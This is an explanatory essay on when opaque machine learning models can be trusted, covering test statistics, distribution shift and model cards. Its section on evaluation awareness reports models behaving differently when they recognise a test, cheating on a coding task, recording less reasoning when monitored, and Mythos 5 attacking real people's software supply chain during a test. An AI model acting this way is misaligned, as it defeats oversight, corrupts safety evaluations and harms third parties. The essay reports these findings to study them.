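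Duede hopes that researchers will supply it by experimenting on networks as they do on other objects of study. He calls the available techniques promising but not yet robust.

### Rare and serious errors

In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys raised another objection to reliabilism. If a face-recognition program names the right suspect 9,999 times and then misidentifies an innocent person, who is sent to prison, it is still 99.99% accurate. Humphreys calls this error statistically insignificant but serious, and argues that it can be enough for us to stop judging the program reliable. People react similarly to human experts. If a doctor gave sound advice for years and then told a patient to drink bleach, her other patients would immediately stop trusting her, because they would doubt how she had arrived at her earlier advice.

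Durán illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. A value related to horizontal velocity was too large for the format its guidance program used, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had reused the program from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path. The error was negligible if counted as one failure among many successes.

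He accepts that Humphreys has found a real difficulty, but replies that people should trace a serious error to the reason for trust that failed and respond accordingly. If the error might be a random fault, they should run the program again under the same conditions, because a random fault is very unlikely to repeat exactly. If conditions have changed, they should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. His example is face recognition during the pandemic, since the programs were not designed for people in masks. If they trusted the system for a bad reason, as with the network for recognising criminals, they should adopt a better standard once one is available.

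Sometimes a necessary check was missing. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants the wider community to debate such systems, and wants doctors to check the patient's history when an output is this serious.

These rules are sensible but mostly apply after an error has done harm. Rerunning a network with fixed weights will normally reproduce its mistake, so the first rule rarely excuses one. The rule about changed conditions works for masks because everyone can see them, but no doctor would have thought to suspend trust in NarxCare because of a dog's prescription. Durán says he is concerned with when trust remains justified and only marginally with how to prevent errors. He also admits his conditions probably don't cover every case, and suspects Humphreys of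 expecting more certainty than any theory can offer.

A reliabilist could also build severity into the standard. Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when more is at stake. They give no formula, but a simple one follows from weighing gains against losses. If a correct output brings a benefit b, a wrong one does harm c, and p is the probability that the output is correct, relying on it is worthwhile when

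p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (b + c)

If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, p must exceed 90%. If it does 9,999 times as much, p must exceed 99.99%, and the makers need a great deal of evidence to show that. The formula accounts for the harm done by serious errors, but it doesn't address Humphreys's other concern, that a gross mistake is evidence that something is wrong with the process.

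### Checks around a black box

Astronomers have worked out in some detail how to use methods whose inner workings they can't inspect. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes. The telescopes are so far apart that many different images fit the same data, so algorithms have to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. The analysis is slow. The team published its first image in 2019 from data collected in 2017, and didn't publish the image from the 2018 data until 2024. Neural networks could speed up the analysis.

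*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can trust an opaque method under certain conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
3. They first test the method in a domain that other methods have already explored.
4. If they go beyond that domain, the results agree with those of independent methods.

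One cosmology project shows why the range of training data matters. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, and its estimates were accurate to within 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and the model was too opaque for anyone to easily tell why.

In a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images, more than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a network. The network then proposed 2,487 new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third of its proposals failed the check, but the search was still useful because experts looked at the proposals before accepting them, so the network did not have to be reliable by itself.

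PRIMO, another machine learning method, produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. It is less opaque than a neural network, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* recommends against relying on the extra detail. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images what fine structure usually accompanies the coarse structure the telescopes can detect. No other method can check that fine structure. The simulations also used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the original picture, so agreement between the two pictures would be weak evidence. Ariane 5 had a simpler version of this problem, because its backup guidance unit ran the same program as the main one and failed in the same way.

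Hospitals can copy much of this, but they face two difficulties that the astronomers don't. A misread scan is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong picture of a black hole. And the independent check on a scan may be a biopsy, which the hospital often hoped to avoid by using the network.

### What each view requires of a manual

Suppose a company sells hospitals a network that marks possible tumours on lung scans. The different views would require different entries in the network's manual.

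- A computational reliabilist would want the test results, the effect of changing the settings or the scanner, the record in other hospitals, the medical basis of the method and any outside criticism.
- London's argument calls for a trial of what happens to patients when doctors use the network.
- Krishnan's would add error rates for different groups of patients, and a procedure for cases where the doctor disagrees.
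- Duede's argument requires the makers to give a reason why untested scans should turn out like tested ones, or to admit that they have none.
- Humphreys's objection calls for a list of the worst known errors, however rare. With Durán's reply, each entry would also say what caused the error and when to stop using the network.
- The astronomers' conditions require an independent check for each kind of result, and a warning against relying on any detail that nobody can check.

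Schmidt and Blatt would divide the material between two readers. The doctor needs training in the network's limits. An independent certifier needs what they call a construction model, which lists the main parts of the system, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Most doctors can't judge this information, so they would rely on the certifier, much as drivers rely on the people who write and enforce tyre standards.

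None of these views requires the manual to explain every weight. They differ most over what justifies the operating conditions it states. A reliabilist can accept "adults, on these four models of scanner" if the network has performed well enough under those conditions and the other evidence supports it. On Duede's view, a good score on those scanners isn't enough to justify that statement, because the next adult's scan may differ from the tested ones in a way that affects the network's output but that no doctor would notice.

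## How much of a manual can be written from tests alone?

A maker that can't explain its network can still test it and report the results. Suppose the company that sells the lung-scan network runs it on 3,000 scans with known diagnoses, and it gets every one right. The network could still make errors on other scans, so the company can write, at most, something like, "Version 4.2 made no errors on 3,000 scans, one per patient, picked at random from last year's records at five hospitals. On scans like these, its error rate is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence." A buyer who overlooks "scans like these" or the version number may rely on the network for kinds of scans, or in a version, that the tests didn't cover.

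### The rule of three

The figure of 0.1% comes from a short calculation. Let p be the share of all such scans that the network gets wrong. It gets one randomly chosen scan right with probability 1 − p, and n independent scans right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the network will still pass 100 tests without an error 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

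(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
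| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The 95% describes the method, not this particular network. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test run in twenty would have no failures. Estimating how likely this network's rate is to be below the limit also requires knowing how often such networks usually fail.

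The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one error in n tests and about 6.3/n with two. If a company finds an error and retrains the network until it passes the same 3,000 scans, it can't go back to the 3/n limit. It has now fitted the network to those scans, so it needs to test on new ones.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 scans come from 300 patients, and the network's errors depend mostly on the patient, the company has something closer to 300 tests and a limit of 1%.

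The more harm an error can do, the more scans the company needs to test. If the network has to be right more than 99.99% of the time, the company would need to show that it reads 30,000 scans without an error, and a doctor would have to establish the right diagnosis for each one.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Fatal car crashes show how much testing a claim about rare failures can require. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

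That minimum assumes the cars kill nobody. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a study would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all. The death rate for human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

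They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they put the cars on sale, and recommended adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot schemes. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma of whether to wait for proof: cars allowed on the road early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash by an unready car might provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

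In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list accepted the arithmetic but questioned the fleet of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A large fleet shortens the wait, but the public takes part in the test because the cars are already in use.

Waymo's robotaxis have come close to the smallest of these distances, having covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Injuries are much more common than deaths, so that distance is enough to draw some conclusions about them. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers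 would have had. An independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The 82% depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. It implies that they would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance, or roughly 380 per 100 million miles. That is about five times the national rate of reported injuries in Kalra and Paddock's study. City streets and unreported injuries probably explain much of the gap, and city drivers are the right comparison for a robotaxi that works in cities. But the figure is weak evidence of how the same car would perform on a mountain road in winter. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, including the fix for school buses, so not all of the miles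 are evidence about the current version.

### Different scanners and different patients

Every limit of the form 3/n depends on the assumption that the tests are a random sample of the cases that will arise in use. Engineers call a failure of this assumption distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differs from the data the model was trained or tested on.

Suppose that 30 of the company's 3,000 test scans came from portable machines, which hospital staff wheel to patients too ill to move, and that the network gets 5% of portable scans wrong but never errs on scans from fixed machines. It has a 21% chance of getting all 30 portable scans right (0.95³⁰), so the company could easily see a perfect result. Its published limit of 0.1% would be true for the five hospitals in the test, where portable scans are 1% of the total and the overall error rate is therefore 0.05%. Then an emergency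 hospital buys the same network. A fifth of this hospital's scans are portable, so the error rate there is 1%, ten times the limit in the manual.

The company could prevent this by giving a separate figure for each kind of scanner, so that a hospital can work out the rate for its own mix. The rule of three would then apply to each kind separately, and thirty portable scans without an error would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 10%, which is high. Publishing that figure would look bad in a brochure, but the emergency hospital would know about the risk. It is hard to know which divisions to make. Makers can separate scans by machine, age or sex because they know these might matter, but a network may be sensitive to something nobody recorded.

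John Zech and colleagues found a case of this in 2018, when they trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% in the other two collections, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. It would also have scored well in further tests on X-rays from the same places.

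In these examples the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, if a hospital had followed the pneumonia model and stopped treating asthma patients first, identical patients would have had a different risk. No test on stored records could have revealed this, because every record came from the time when asthma patients got faster care.

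### Why a beam needs fewer tests

Engineers also test steel beams in only a few conditions, and nobody objects. For a beam that rests on supports at both ends with a load F in the middle, the sag is

sag = F × L³ / (48 × E × I)

where L is the distance between the supports, E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. The sag is proportional to the load, so if 10 kilonewtons bend the beam by 4 mm, 5 kilonewtons will bend it by 2 mm, and no one has to try. The greatest stress in the steel is proportional to the load as well. A beam that has carried 20 kilonewtons without damage will therefore carry any smaller load in the same place. The theory also includes its own limit, since the formula stops working when the steel begins to yield, and engineers know at what stress that happens. Repeated loading and rust weaken a beam in other ways, for which they have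 other tests.

Kalra and Paddock draw a similar contrast between self-driving systems and other car parts. Most parts are much simpler, and engineers can define their operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. For instance, engineers can test a curtain airbag by measuring how fast it inflates over a range of temperatures and impacts.

A network may not behave so smoothly between two tested inputs. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence. They changed each pixel by about the smallest amount an image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

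A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tumour". Suppose one image has a total of 3, and every number in it is changed by 0.004, upwards where the weight is negative and downwards where it is positive. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00004, but together the 150,000 changes lower it by 6. The total falls to −3, so the model no longer classifies the image as "tumour".

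If someone instead changes each number by 0.004 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel. The total typically moves by about 0.015, and the answer stays the same. So a company could add random noise to millions of scans and truthfully report no errors, even though an almost invisible change of another kind would reverse any of those answers. The danger may be small for a hospital, since someone has to compute such changes deliberately, but a bank or an email provider has to expect attackers who will do so.

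Mathematicians can give a network something like the beam's formula if they can prove a limit K on how fast its score changes:

change in score ≤ K × change in input

If K, the most the score can change per unit of distance between inputs, is 0.5 and a scan scores 3, then no input within a distance of 6 can score below zero. One test would then cover every untested scan within that distance. Researchers have proved limits of this kind, but for large networks they are usually too loose to be useful, or they cover only tiny changes to the pixels. Scans from a different hospital differ by more than that, and nobody has a formula for the distance between one hospital's patients and another's.

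### Equal scores, different models

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied the problem behind Duede's doubt about track records, which they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use.

One of their illustrations is the standard model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. Each patient infects β people a day at first and remains infectious for D days, so the number of patients initially grows at the rate β − 1/D. With invented numbers, a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows by 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Nobody can tell the two apart from early case counts, however many there are. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once with the first disease, and less than 5% with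 the second. A forecaster who fits the model to the early counts will get one pair of values or another for reasons unrelated to the disease.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual inputs, such as pixelated pictures. They found the same pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease when they tested those networks on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

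An experiment the year before by Tom McCoy and colleagues had a more extreme result. They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On such pairs, the worst copy got none right and the best got 66%.

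These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and developers can rarely afford to train a very large model many times to see how much the results differ. But the experiments still matter for any manual written from test results. A factory can test a few tyres and sell the rest because tyres from one production line are similar enough. Networks from one training procedure may differ too much for this, so a test result applies only to the particular file of parameters tested, and retraining the network makes the old stress tests out of date, even if the data and settings are the same. Unlike tyres, though, copies of the same file are exactly alike.

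### A theory of one network

Even if test results can't be extended safely, a maker could collect them in one place and turn them into rules that people can read. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. It draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that a good scientific theory has to be useful and fit everything people have observed, but need not be true about what they can't observe. A theory of a network would therefore describe its observed behaviour and make no claim about its hidden reasoning.

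They place three obligations on anyone who maintains such a theory:

- **Empirical adequacy.** The theory must give the same output as the network for every input on record, with no exceptions.
- **Adaptability.** When a new observation contradicts the theory, the maintainers must revise it by a procedure they have set out in advance.
- **Auditability.** They must document their assumptions, choices and revisions well enough for an outsider to check them.

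The theory's central part is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can follow. Søgaard's trade-off allowed a short description to differ from the network in some cases. Müller and colleagues require the description to match the network on every recorded case, however long that makes it.

They tried this on a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age groups from seven measurements such as size and weight. Their program, CoBoT, goes through the snails one at a time:

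1. It runs the network on the snail's measurements and records the answer.
2. It uses an existing tool called LIME to estimate which measurements mattered most. LIME makes 5,000 slightly altered versions of the snail and tracks how the network's answers change. CoBoT keeps at most three measurements.
3. It looks for a rule that covers the snail. Each rule is a "box", a range for each of the chosen measurements together with an age group.
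4. If the snail falls in a box with the right age group, nothing changes. If it falls outside every box, CoBoT widens one or makes a new one. If it falls in a box with the wrong age group, CoBoT dissolves that box and redistributes the snails in it.

If two snails have identical values for the chosen measurements but get different answers from the network, CoBoT allows one more measurement per rule and starts again from the stored observations. This was never necessary in this experiment. After 4,177 snails, CoBoT had 20 boxes, two of which contained a single snail. Only 187 snails, or 4.5%, had required a revision. A fish farmer could read 20 rules in a few minutes. The program can also report how a snail's measurements would have to differ for the network to put it in another group.

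CoBoT adjusted the rules until they matched the network on all 4,177 recorded snails, so their perfect agreement there is guaranteed. We therefore can't use the rule of three to conclude that the rules disagree with the network on less than 0.1% of snails. The 4.5% is more informative because each snail was new when CoBoT first encountered it, although this figure includes the beginning, when there were no rules. Müller and colleagues say that the theory guarantees nothing about unobserved behaviour. They also note that many surrogates can fit the same observations while following different logic, so the description is underspecified too. They added the LIME scores partly to narrow the choice of surrogate.

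The rules are also harder to use than they look. Finding out which measurements matter for a new snail requires LIME, which runs the network thousands of times, so a farmer with the 20 rules on paper but no access to the network couldn't always tell which one to apply. The theory also describes the network rather than the snails. The network was right about only 64% of the snails in its validation test, so even a theory that matched its predictions perfectly would be wrong about more than a third of them.

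The proposal assumes that the network stays fixed. If its makers retrain it, they need a new theory, though they can reuse the old inputs to start building one. This may be practical for a network in a medical device that changes once a year. It would be much harder for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks and that takes any text as input instead of seven numbers.

### When a model recognises the test

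So far the tests have differed from use by accident, but a capable language model can itself create a difference by recognising a test and behaving differently. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and it has become common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, describes recent findings. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

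A model can suspect a test and still act as it would anywhere else, so the 96% doesn't by itself make the results wrong. A more relevant figure comes from Anthropic's own audits, in which it used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for this, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

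Models may behave better when they think someone is checking, and one informal experiment supports this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. With one added sentence at the start, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task and took a couple of days, and the post calls the work very tentative.

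Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

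Because the error can go either way, a maker can't correct for it by adding a safety margin to the test result. A maker also can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

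Volkswagen's software also recognised an official test, and researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can do something similar by measuring a model's behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track how this differs from behaviour in tests. But Volkswagen's engineers knew which signs their program used to detect a test, while a model's makers have to discover which signs it uses. A company can collect portable scans if they are missing from a test set, but it is much harder to create tests that a capable model will reliably treat as ordinary work.

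Measurements from real use also come too late for a manual that must be ready on release day, and monitoring can affect them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. Until makers have better methods, they should report safety test scores together with how often the model recognised the test and how its behaviour changed when it did. Anthropic published an estimate of the first for Mythos 5.2, but cheema found little or no estimate of the second.

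## What do model cards and datasheets tell a user?

After testing a model, its maker still has to pass the results on to users. The best-known formats for reporting them date from 2018, when three groups of researchers adapted documents engineers already used for other products.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics. Every capacitor comes with a datasheet, because small differences between capacitors can matter a great deal in a circuit. Datasets also have peculiarities that affect whatever people build from them, but there was no standard way to describe them. The paper lists questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance, including whether the data are a sample of something larger and whether anything about their collection might affect later uses. A hospital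 that answered the last question carefully could have warned users of the pneumonia model about its asthma patients.

The researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections. After lawyers commented, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

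In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. They mainly wanted makers to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions. They compared this with crash tests, in which engineers started using dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

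*FactSheets*, a paper from IBM (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), models its documentation on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer, rather than an outside laboratory, states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, such as speech translation, because a service may combine several models and can be unsafe even if each part is safe on its own.

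All three groups borrowed the form of an engineering document without the standards behind it. A capacitor's datasheet relies on international standards for making and testing components, and a declaration of conformity requires a standard to conform to. Machine learning had no equivalent standards in 2018. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. Arnold and colleagues thought suppliers should not choose their own measures and test conditions, since they might choose flattering ones, and wanted standards precise enough for customers to repeat the tests.

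### The fields of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example model cards. One describes the model behind Perspective API, a real product that rates how toxic readers are likely to find online comments.

| Field | What it should contain | The Perspective API card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | A neural network developed by Jigsaw in 2017 |
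| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments; not fully automated moderation or judgements about individuals |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Words for frequently attacked groups, by sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them | How well the model separates toxic from harmless comments for each group |
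| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing them | Artificial comments, made by putting different group names into the same sentences |
| Training data | The same details, if the maker can disclose them | Comments from forums such as Wikipedia's, with labels from members of the public; the dataset is private |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Results for versions 1 and 5 |
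| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and precautions | The project's values; to protect privacy, the model ignores a user's history |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns | The artificial comments cover only a small set of cases |

The card gives good answers to some of the six questions for a manual. It states the model's purpose clearly and rules out two tempting uses. It also shows that version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" or "gay" and that version 5 did better, so a customer who still has version 1 can see why she should replace it.

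The card is vaguer about operating conditions. Someone who runs a forum for doctors can't tell whether the model suits the way doctors write. The card also doesn't give a language or a minimum length, though Mitchell and colleagues suggest including limits such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A moderator can find out which groups' comments the model handles badly, but not what to do if it starts flagging harmless ones, because the template has no field specifically for this.

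The performance figures are also hard to use, because they measure how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, not how many harmless comments it would flag at a given setting. The other example card, for a model that finds smiling faces in photographs, does give error rates, but a user has to know which rates still apply to her own photographs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misses 10% of smiling faces and wrongly labels 5% of the others as smiling.

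| | 1,000 test photographs | 1,000 of the user's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 500 | 100 |
| Smiling faces that the model finds | 450 | 90 |
| Other faces that it labels "smiling" | 25 | 45 |
| Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong | 5% | 33% |

The model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both columns, but its "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for this user because fewer people in her photographs are smiling. The smile detector's card includes the false discovery rate, which is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong. To use it, a reader also needs to know what share of the test faces were smiling.

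A card can describe operating conditions better. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) praise the chip maker Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in colour images of 960 by 544 pixels. The card lists cases where the model might not perform as expected, including dark scenes, objects more than a stated percentage hidden, and objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels.

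An installer can use the pixel limit without knowing anything about neural networks. Suppose a camera's view is 10 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, and widens in proportion. A face 15 cm wide covers about 14 pixels at 10 metres and 10 pixels at about 14 metres. The installer should not count on the model to find faces farther away than that. The limit is almost as practical as the maximum load on a tyre placard, but like Tesla's list of conditions for Autosteer, it only identifies cases where the model is likely to fail.

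### How complete are the cards?

PeopleNet's card is unusual. Bhat and colleagues examined 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained models, 24 model cards from the software site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. They checked each document against 22 yes-or-no questions. For 18 questions, fewer than half the documents contained the information. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model. About a third linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points.

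Hugging Face labels every model's description a "model card". On average, these descriptions contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards, so the label alone seems to have had little effect.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied far more cards but in less detail, using a program to search for keywords that indicated each section. In October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

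| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were most likely to describe how they had made the model, and much less likely to describe how well it worked or where it failed. Only 27.2% of the Limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself, as opposed to its data or general disclaimers, so fewer than one card in twenty had a section that did this (0.174 × 0.272 ≈ 0.047). The Evaluation sections tended to give overall averages instead of results for separate groups.

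Nearly all popular models now have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found one for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026, but describes the cards' quality as highly uneven. Less popular datasets are documented far less often. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a study in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias.

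In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues (2025) read 90 cards from four websites in April 2025. They picked the most popular or trending models, so their results probably make cards in general look better than they are. Sixty-nine cards covered intended use, but with more about how to run the model than what it was for. Only 39 had information about training data, 38 about limitations, 36 about evaluation and 15 about misuse. Five of the 50 cards from Hugging Face were mostly empty. Nvidia's cards were more thorough, while those on Kaggle, another site for sharing models, rarely went beyond basic details and intended use.

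Of these cards, 42% covered limitations, compared with 39% for the top 100 models in 2022. The two teams chose and counted cards differently, but the figures give little sign that makers of popular models had become more willing to discuss limitations.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reported on the documents for five leading models and on 100 Hugging Face model cards, and counted 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them, and information about evaluation under 52. Without standard headings, an engineer comparing two models may have to read both documents in full to find the same fact.

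Mamirov and colleagues also built a program to score the public documentation of 50 models. It searches the web for information on each topic, and three language models decide by majority vote whether the information is detailed, superficial or absent. Safety tests and severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, make up 45% of the score. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. The documentation of large developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, but most providers scored below 60%.

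The models lost the most points for missing information about deceptive behaviour (148 points), hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model presents as fact (124), and child safety (116). Each topic was worth 200 points in all, or 4 per model.

These scores measure how much a developer has written, not whether it is true or whether the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for reporting in detail that its model often deceives people. A majority vote also doesn't correct mistakes that all three language models make. The judges had no "not applicable" option, so a model that only finds objects in photographs could lose points because nobody had tested it for deception. This may explain part of the gap between large and small providers.

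### Do cards and datasheets change what people do?

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had at most 100 words of documentation. The team posted 26 of the cards one week and 16 the next. They compared each group's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after posting, and made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

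Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of the comparison group did not change significantly. But downloads of the 26 models rose by only 2.2%, about the same as in their comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the larger batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the smaller batch also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison group too. The experiment leaves it unclear whether cards increase downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of a manual's value, because a good manual should sometimes lead a reader to decide against using the product.

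Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied how readily engineers notice, analyse and act on ethical problems while they prepare training data. Mishra (2021) summarises an experiment with 23 machine learning engineers, some of whom received a datasheet for a dataset with ethical problems. All but one of those who received the datasheet opened it. They were also more likely to mention possible problems as they worked, and they relied on it heavily when working out the details. This is good evidence that engineers will use a datasheet if someone hands it to them. It is weaker evidence that busy engineers would look for one themselves, or that they would give up a convenient dataset after reading it.

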